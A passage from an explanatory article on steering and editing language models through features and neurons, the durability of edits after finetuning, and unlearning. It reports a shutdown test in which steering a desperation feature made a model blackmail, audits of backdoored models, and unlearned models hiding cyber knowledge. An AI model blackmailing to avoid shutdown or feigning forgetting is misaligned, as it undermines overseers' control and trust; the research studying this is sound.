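where each Δ is the difference in a feature's average activation between the two sets. If text about the Golden Gate Bridge raises a bridge feature by 3, a San Francisco feature by 2 and a tourism feature by 1, the difference of means is 3**d**₁ + 2**d**₂ + **d**₃. Steering with the bridge feature alone keeps one of the three terms. That should be more precise, but it also leaves out much of what the model normally does when the concept comes up.

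Newer SAE methods restore many of the missing terms. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes methods that select features by comparing the two sets of text and combine them into one vector, and tests this approach on Gemma-2-2B with between 100 and 1,500 features. A vector built from 1,500 features is effectively a population code, so even if it steers well, that is little evidence that a single selective feature is a good way to steer behaviour.

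SAEs may also help more with some concepts than with others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicts that SAE features should improve less on a difference of means when the concept is "linearly accessible", meaning that a weighted sum of the activations can pick it out.

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov gave a different reply to AxBench in 2025, arguing that SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features". Researchers had mostly chosen features by the text that activates them. Arad and colleagues gave each feature an input score for this and an output score for whether turning it up makes the model produce the words it is supposed to promote. Features rarely scored high on both. Discarding those with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

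If that holds generally, much of the SAEs' poor showing came from choosing them by the wrong half. (Gur-Arieh and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about labels.)

### What a feature writes and what reads it

Selectivity describes what activates a unit. Steering depends on what the unit writes and on which later parts of the model read it. For a small push of size α along **d**, the change in some later feature is approximately

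change ≈ α × (**g** · **d**)

where **g** lists how fast the later feature's activation rises as each number in the residual stream rises. Nothing in this formula refers to **e**, the vector that decides when the steered feature activates. Two features could activate on exactly the same words and have opposite effects, if one writes along **g** and the other writes against it. The vector **g** also depends on the rest of the text, because a later feature that is far below its threshold won't respond to a small push at all.

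Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a Claude model to name the colour of grass in one word. Two features were active on the word *green* in similar layers, had similar top examples, and directly promoted similar tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to *Red*, while suppressing the other had no effect.

The two features differed in their connections to later features. The effective one was connected to features for naming colours in many languages, including one that makes the model output the word *green*. The other was connected to features for colour codes in web pages, such as the digits in #6dbe5b. Suppressing this second feature did work when the researchers asked for the code for green instead, changing the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

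To find such connections, Goel and colleagues calculate from the weights how strongly the vector that one feature writes drives each later feature, then scale the result by how often the two features are active together. The scaling matters because many connections in the weights are never used, as Turner, Wu and Batson had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They then tested whether this information helps with prediction. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where suppressing only one feature in the group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. The score is

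(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text, and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| That text, and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

A score of 0.355 means that the right feature ranked about 2.4 on average in a group of five, where guessing would give 3. This is a modest gain from only ten groups, and Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary. Activating text scored near chance partly because they chose features that this kind of description couldn't tell apart. It may still be useful for choosing among features that look different, but the results do show that two features can pass the same inspection and do different things.

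Goel and colleagues applied the same method to a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that it has material for blackmailing the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several candidate features related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail the person when turned up. It was also the only candidate whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it.

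Researchers can also select features for both their activation and their effect on the output from the start. Saha and colleagues wanted Llama-3-8B to answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. For Hindi, they gave each feature one score for how much more it activates on Hindi than on the same sentences in English, and another for how much a small push along it raises the probability of Hindi words. They multiplied the two scores, so a feature has to do well on both. One that activates only on Hindi but doesn't make Hindi more likely scores zero.

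### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every feature by steering with it takes a lot of compute when the dictionary has tens of thousands of them. Duan tested whether measurements that need little compute could predict which features will steer cleanly, using 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan added its written vector at the last token of many short passages and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently adding the vector moves the model's output scores in the same direction across passages. Collateral spread is how many features in a later layer move by more than a small amount.

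The predictions came from properties that need no steering, such as:

- how close the feature's written vector is to those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary ("crowding")
- how strongly that vector affects the output scores directly
- how many other features tend to be active at the same time

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for features left out of the fitting.

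| Model | Stability | Collateral spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.631 |

These correlations are useful but far too weak to trust for a single feature. How often a feature activates was a much worse guide. Averaged over eight measures of side effects, the full set of predictors beat it by 0.19 to 0.45. This is evidence that rare activation, which makes a feature look specific, isn't much of a guide to whether its effects are specific.

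No single property predicted collateral spread well in every case. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 Small, with a correlation of 0.466. In Llama, the direct effect on the output scores had a similar correlation (0.464). An editor would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and each SAE.

Duan also used the predictions to pick features, then steered with those features on new passages. In GPT-2 Small, the features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.610 against 0.538) and disturbed about 13 per cent fewer later features for the same size of effect. In Llama, they disturbed about a quarter fewer but were no more stable. With an SAE four times as large for the same model, picking features this way helped less reliably.

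The stability scores in Llama are perhaps the most discouraging results. A score of 1 would mean that a feature moves the output along the same line in every passage. Even the features predicted to be clean averaged 0.22, compared with 0.88 in the much smaller Pythia-70M. The comparison between models is rough, because Duan used a single strength in most of the experiments, and the same strength may have a weaker effect in one model than in another. Still, a feature whose effect changes from passage to passage is hard to use for steering, even if its label is well chosen.

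Testing one feature at one strength can also miss what it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends testing each feature at many strengths, alone and together with related features, and comparing the results with those from random directions. When only one feature changes, neighbouring features can compensate, much as later layers do after an ablation. The kind of effect can also change as the strength increases, so a label based on the text that most activates a feature may describe when it is active but not what it causes.

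### Steering with neurons

If the written vector is what matters, a researcher may not need an SAE, because every MLP neuron already writes a vector. Shone and Dunlap tested this in November 2026 in several applications to AI safety. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate them, automatic descriptions, and the effect of their written vectors on the output. Shone and Dunlap then steered the models' behaviour with these neurons' written vectors, which worked about as well as trained methods.

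That result is striking, given that the field had moved away from neurons. Neurons come with the model, while the competing tools require a trained dictionary or labelled examples. Neurons did less well as detectors. They generally found harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Here too, a good steering vector need not come from a good detector. A steering vector made from a neuron's *w* applies whether or not the neuron is active, so its success is evidence that *w* has a usable meaning, but almost no evidence of how selective the neuron is. For example, the *John* neuron adds the same name for a password cracker and a Gospel author, but its *w* might still steer well toward *John*.

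Shone and Dunlap read the written vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions give very noisy estimates, which corrupt the average, and that discarding them improves the readings. But even the improved version applies one fixed translation per layer, so a vector gets the same reading in every context. If other models are like Llama in Duan's tests, the effect of a push will often differ from that average.

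Small groups of neurons can also control particular steps of a computation. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. On questions that require identifying a city's state and then that state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. This is much closer to what an editor wants than making a model talk about bridges, although the steering again acts on a group of neurons rather than a single one.

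The website *Neuron Persona Library* records the effects of pushing single neurons in Qwen3-8B without selecting them first. Each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down, and the model was asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus.

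The push had a size of

α × (typical length of the residual stream) / (length of *w*)

times the neuron's written vector, with α starting at 1.25 and falling to as little as 0.5 if the reply made no sense. At 1.25, the added vector is longer than everything the model had in the residual stream at that point. If the two are at right angles, the push makes up about 61 per cent of the squared length of the result. No single neuron normally has anything like that influence.

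So a neuron that makes Qwen answer as a virus at this strength may have nothing to do with the model's identity in ordinary use. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also changed when the only difference was how prompts were grouped for processing, though 536 of 580 clear personas came back in a repeat. The makers asked only one question, so the site doesn't show what else each push would have changed.

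### Rewriting what a neuron adds

Adding a steering vector **d** to the residual stream changes every token it is applied to by the same amount. Editing the weights to replace the vector a neuron writes, *w*, with *w* + **d**, as in the earlier example of the chess-and-football unit, adds **d** in proportion to the neuron's activation. This edit steers the model only when the neuron fires, so the steering depends on the neuron's selectivity.

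In this arrangement, the editor can choose a neuron for what it detects and supply the effect separately. It no longer matters much whether the neuron's original output was useful for steering, since the editor is adding a new output. High selectivity helps here, but it doesn't completely contain the edit's effects. Once the edit changes one token, the text that follows is different, so neurons that would have been inactive may activate.

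AI agents have begun to make edits of this kind. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming", in which a leading language model examined the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to find out why Qwen got stuck in loops while reasoning. The agent changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers, about 0.016 per cent of Qwen's weights. Qwen's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

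That is a huge improvement from 128 neurons. But the experiment included no random edits of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the particular vectors the agent wrote. If almost any disturbance in those layers would have broken the loops, the success is weak evidence that the agent understood the cause. Wang and Veitch's results with random attention heads are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

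Koltcov and colleagues added the missing comparisons. They gave an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and allowed it up to 50 test runs. One of the agent's tasks was to raise the model's score on differential equations, as measured by BLEU, which rates how closely an answer's notation matches that of a reference answer.

The agent changed at most 0.0084 per cent of the weights, about 129,000 numbers, which is as many as there are in the vectors that 84 neurons write. This raised the score by 24 to 32 per cent on one type of equation and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on another, but the share of correct solutions did not change. The model had already solved around nine in ten of these equations on the development set, and the agent had worked out that the model was losing points for its notation, such as the braces that the references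 put around subscripts.

This is a rather good edit. The agent found a narrow behaviour and changed it by altering a tiny part of the weights, without affecting the model's mathematics. Unlike in AxBench, changing the model's internals achieved something that an instruction in the prompt did not. But someone who looked only at the score would have thought the model had become better at equations.

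A second task left less room for that misunderstanding. The agent edited the same model to sort short comments into seven classes of emotion, and in three runs it raised the average F1 score on hidden test data from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. Koltcov and colleagues then used a standard statistical method to write a classifier into the weights that the agent had selected, and it scored 0.424. So once the agent had decided where to edit and in what form, an ordinary procedure could set the values of the weights about as well. It remains open whether an ordinary search could also have found a good place to edit.

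### Models built for editing

All of these methods start from a model that nobody designed for editing. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, tries to train one whose units are clean handles from the beginning. Each unit combines two detectors, *A* and *B*, whose values always lie between 0 and 1, in one of two ways:

- "*A* and *B*": *A* × *B*
- "*A* and not *B*": *A* × (1 − *B*)

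With *A* at 0.9 and *B* at 0.8, the "and" unit is 0.72 and the "and not" unit is 0.18. If *B* falls to 0.1, the units' values become 0.09 and 0.81.

To make the detectors decisive, Oskin penalises values in the middle of the range by adding *v*(1 − *v*) to the training loss for each value *v*. This backfired at first. The average of that penalty is

μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the detector's average value. A detector that is fully on for half of all inputs and off for the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25, or 0. A dead one that is always off also has a penalty of 0, and training finds it easier to produce. Oskin's remedy is to require each detector to vary by a minimum amount. In the resulting model, 78 per cent of the detectors in the feed-forward blocks were both decisive and responsive to context, and the model predicted text about as well as a conventional one.

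In the deep layers, edits to these units were 50 to 184 times more local than edits to ordinary neurons. An "and" unit also addresses a problem with the entity cells described earlier, which write the same vector whatever someone asks about the person. If *A* detected Mara Lindqvist and *B* detected questions about employment, an edit to their "and" unit would change the model's answer about her employer but not about her birthplace. An ordinary neuron with a single reading vector can't express this combination. The gated neurons in most current models multiply two readings, so they may sometimes approximate it, but their values have no fixed range and can be negative.

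The training of Oskin's model constrains what a unit detects but not what it writes, so the gap between reading and writing remains. Most of the feed-forward detectors were selective, but only about half had outputs that matched a recognisable category of words. Abstract concepts were still spread over many units, and more so in deeper layers.

A further penalty, which discourages units from being active together, reduced the number of units representing one concept from 562 to one, which an editor could change, with no measured loss of quality. This is about as close as anyone has come to deliberately building a grandmother cell. Because the penalty prevents concepts from sharing parts, Oskin expects the model to do worse when it has to combine ideas in unfamiliar ways, but has not yet measured how much worse.

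## Do selective units and edits survive further training?

Developers often finetune an edited model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, does a particular job or refuses certain requests. Finetuning could change an edited neuron's role, or it could undo the edit without changing that role.

### Neurons after finetuning

Neurons in language models seem to be more stable than cells in the mouse parietal cortex, which took on different roles within weeks. In the second of their November 2026 posts, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given unusual behaviours. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Others behaved badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, or had picked up a trait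 from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during the original training.

They also tested whether this helps an auditor who doesn't know what a model was finetuned to do. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes 68 small adapters, 58 of which gave a model a hidden behaviour and ten of which did not. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified the behaviour 40 per cent of the time with only the model's output, and 61 per cent when it could also push the model along the directions that finetuning had changed most. Adding information about individual neurons raised this to 75 per cent.

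One model was finetuned to talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the output, but the auditor with neuron information identified it all three times. That would be difficult if finetuning had greatly changed what the neurons do. However, the audit didn't measure how many neurons kept their function, and finetuning with small adapters is a milder test than months of further training.

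Finetuning can also make a neuron lose its selectivity while it keeps its meaning. The neuron contributes its activation *a* times its output weights *w*, and finetuning can change when *a* is large without changing *w*. Suppose an editor has added a vector **d** to what a neuron for railways writes, and a company then finetunes the model to recommend trains whenever someone mentions a holiday. The neuron may still stand for railways, but it now fires on text about holidays, so the edit adds **d** there too.

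### Features that depend on the random seed

Finetuning normally leaves a model's neurons in place, so a researcher can look up the same neuron afterwards. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) don't have this advantage, because they depend on the SAE's own training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the SAE's starting weights.

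They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its reading and writing vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42 per cent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

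Some of the unshared features looked like good targets for editing. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its closest available partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

The share depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the penalty on total activation described earlier than between SAEs of a newer design, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported more than 90 per cent overlap for smaller SAEs trained with that penalty. Larger SAEs had less overlap, so using them to find more specific features may also make the features less reproducible.

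Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a reason to worry less about unstable features. Across many models and types of SAE, the features that reappeared with new seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. As a group, though, they tended to lie in the same region of activation space across seeds.

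For example, suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with three features at right angles, and another SAE has a feature at an equal angle to all three. Its similarity to each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it would count as unshared, although it lies entirely within the region that the first SAE covers. Both SAEs cover the same region but divide it into different features.

A researcher can save the vector of an unshared feature and keep using it to steer the model it came from. But if someone trains a new SAE on a finetuned version of the model and can't find the old feature, either the model has changed or the new SAE has divided the same space differently. If two SAEs trained on the same model share 30 per cent of their features, about 70 per cent would seem to disappear even if finetuning had changed nothing.

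Reusing the old seed might improve the match, but some of the similarity could then come from the shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this happened in an earlier study, which matched features between layers of Gemma 2 using SAEs with the same seed.

### Edited facts after finetuning

Edits seem to be less durable than the facts a model learned in its original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew well, using ROME and three other methods. They then finetuned the model in four ways on data unrelated to the edits. For comparison, they tracked 100 unedited facts that the model also knew well. Recall of these unedited facts dropped from 100 to about 80 per cent after editing but stayed there through all four kinds of finetuning, while recall of the edited facts generally fell.

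ROME's edits survived best when the finetuning data consisted of short factual statements in the same format as the edits. ROME and MEMIT had the least durable edits after finetuning on ordinary web text, film reviews and instructions. MALMEN relies on a second network, as MEND does, and its edits lasted about as well as the unedited facts except after finetuning on the short factual statements.

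The comparison may be a little biased against edits. Wen and Zhang chose unedited facts to which the model gave a very high probability, but they stopped each edit once its loss fell below a threshold. If an edited answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, a small disturbance can make one of them more probable instead.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured these losses over 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of finetuning. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits from the ZsRE dataset that worked before and after finetuning on commonsense questions. The adapter type was LoRA.

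| Model | Editing method | Before finetuning | After training an adapter | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training all the weights erases more edits than training an adapter, with average relative losses of 38 and 29 per cent on ZsRE. These averages are a poor guide to individual models, because training all the weights reduced the success rate by about 5 per cent in GPT-J and about 74 per cent in Llama-2. The loss also depends on the number of edits. When GPT-J was edited with MEMIT and then trained with an adapter, its success rate fell from 99.1 to 88.8 per cent with 100 edits,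 and from 96.6 to 66.5 per cent with 10,000.

For GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, the success rate rose after finetuning all the weights, because some edits that had failed began to work. An overall rate can therefore hide losses. If 80 of 100 edits work, and finetuning breaks 10 of them and repairs 12 others, the rate rises to 82 per cent even though one in eight of the edits that worked no longer do. Cheng and colleagues also report the share of working edits that break, which measures these losses directly.

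Further training can remove an edit without restoring the old fact. After AlphaEdit and full finetuning, Llama-2 scored 48 or 49 per cent on CounterFact's choice between the new answer and the old one, whether it had received 100 edits or 10,000. A model that had returned to its old answers should score far below that, so Llama-2 seems to have lost both answers.

#### Why edits fade

In the earlier example of an edit that outweighs the old fact, *Calder Rail* scored 8 and *Northgate Bank* scored 5. If finetuning weakens the edit to 60 per cent of its strength, *Calder Rail* falls to 4.8 and the model returns to the old answer. An original fact has no earlier answer for the model to return to, which may be part of why it lasts longer.

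The edit can weaken even if finetuning never touches the matrix that contains it. As in long sequences of edits, changes to earlier layers can alter the keys. If Mara's key shifts from *k* to *k*′, a ROME edit contributes

*p*(*k*, *k*′) × **δ**

The earlier interference formula also applies to the old and new keys of one fact, so an overlap of 0.6 between them leaves 60 per cent of the edit.

Shifting keys could also explain why two studies seem to disagree about which layers to protect. Wen and Zhang found that edits in GPT-2 XL lasted as well as unedited facts when they finetuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, and that training the layers around the edit did the most harm. Cheng and colleagues found that finetuning only the unedited layers erased more edits than finetuning every layer. But their unedited layers included those before the edits, where training changes the keys. Wen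 and Zhang's last layers came well after the edit, so training them left the keys unchanged.

AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama-2, finetuning an adapter lowered MEMIT's score by about 10 percentage points and AlphaEdit's by about 35. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit writes in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. This is the method's main strength, but it may also let finetuning overwrite the edits without making the model worse at its task.

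This explanation is incomplete. Plain gradient descent updates a matrix only along the directions of its inputs, so training on text that never activates a direction would leave the weights along it unchanged. Either the finetuning data did activate those directions, or something else, such as shifting keys, weakened the edits.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget something, often for safety. Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some scored close to 25 per cent, the rate for random guessing among four options, which by the usual measure meant that unlearning had worked.

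The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the possible answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter. As 新智元 reports, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. To choose a letter, a model must both know the answer and match it to its label. Training can disrupt the matching but leave the knowledge intact, so a model can pass an efficacy test without having forgotten anything.

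The mechanism that blocked the knowledge differed between models. In some, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's internal computation. In others, the middle layers seemed to compute the answer, which was then suppressed near the output. According to 新智元, this suppression came from neurons that were already active on all kinds of text and that training had made much more active. Suppressing a narrow body of knowledge therefore didn't require selective neurons. In several models, undoing a small part of the change made some of the right answers rank first again.

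In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap targeted particular facts more directly and got a different result. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model get the fact wrong. When they interfered with the neurons that helped it recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another celebrated Latin American author, instead of García Márquez. The model seemed to choose an answer that fitted the remaining clues. In most of the unlearned models, the right answer usually still came first.

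### Telling removal from suppression

Researchers disagree about what separates suppressing knowledge from erasing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale from suppressing behaviour, through weakening the internal knowledge, to removing it, and places most gradient-based methods at the suppression end. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. By that test, it classes NPO, a common gradient-based method, as erasure. Yet Shone and Dunlap found that NPO, among other methods, suppresses answers near the output. The studies may have used different models, but the result could also depend on how someone asks for the answer.

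*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", proposes a stricter standard. If *D* is all the training data and *F* is the part to forget, the unlearned model should resemble

Train(*D* ∖ *F*)

which is a model trained from the start without *F*. By this standard, editing Mara's employer is not removal, because it overwrites an answer and makes no attempt to reproduce a model that never learned the old one. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that bury a fact under conflicting information, which mask the fact and may still leak it under careful questioning.

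The comparison model matters because a model that had never read the hazardous material could still answer some questions correctly. It might rank the right answer first on 40 per cent of them, for example, by using general knowledge of computing to rule out some of the options. An unlearned model that also scored 40 per cent could therefore be ignorant of the material, but a score of 10 per cent would be more suspicious, because avoiding the right answer so consistently requires some way of recognising it. The 14 models that usually ranked the right answer first did much better than random guessing, but part of that may come from knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

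Retraining a large model without *F* is usually too expensive. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights and may make the model less useful. A cheaper test, which Guo and colleagues ran on athletes' sports, is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask it about the rest. This works only if nobody could infer the rest from the retaught facts. 新智元 reports that when Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran this test in 2024, accuracy on the facts the model had not been retaught returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning.

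For an edited fact, a researcher can also record which answer the model gives when it stops giving the new one. Wen and Zhang sorted the model's answers during finetuning into the edited answer, the original answer, another answer of the same kind, and anything else. If the model's answer for Mara's employer changes back from *Calder Rail* to *Northgate Bank* after training on text that mentions neither, the edit had only hidden the old fact. If the model instead names another company, the old fact may be gone, or the model may still contain it but no longer retrieve it for that question.
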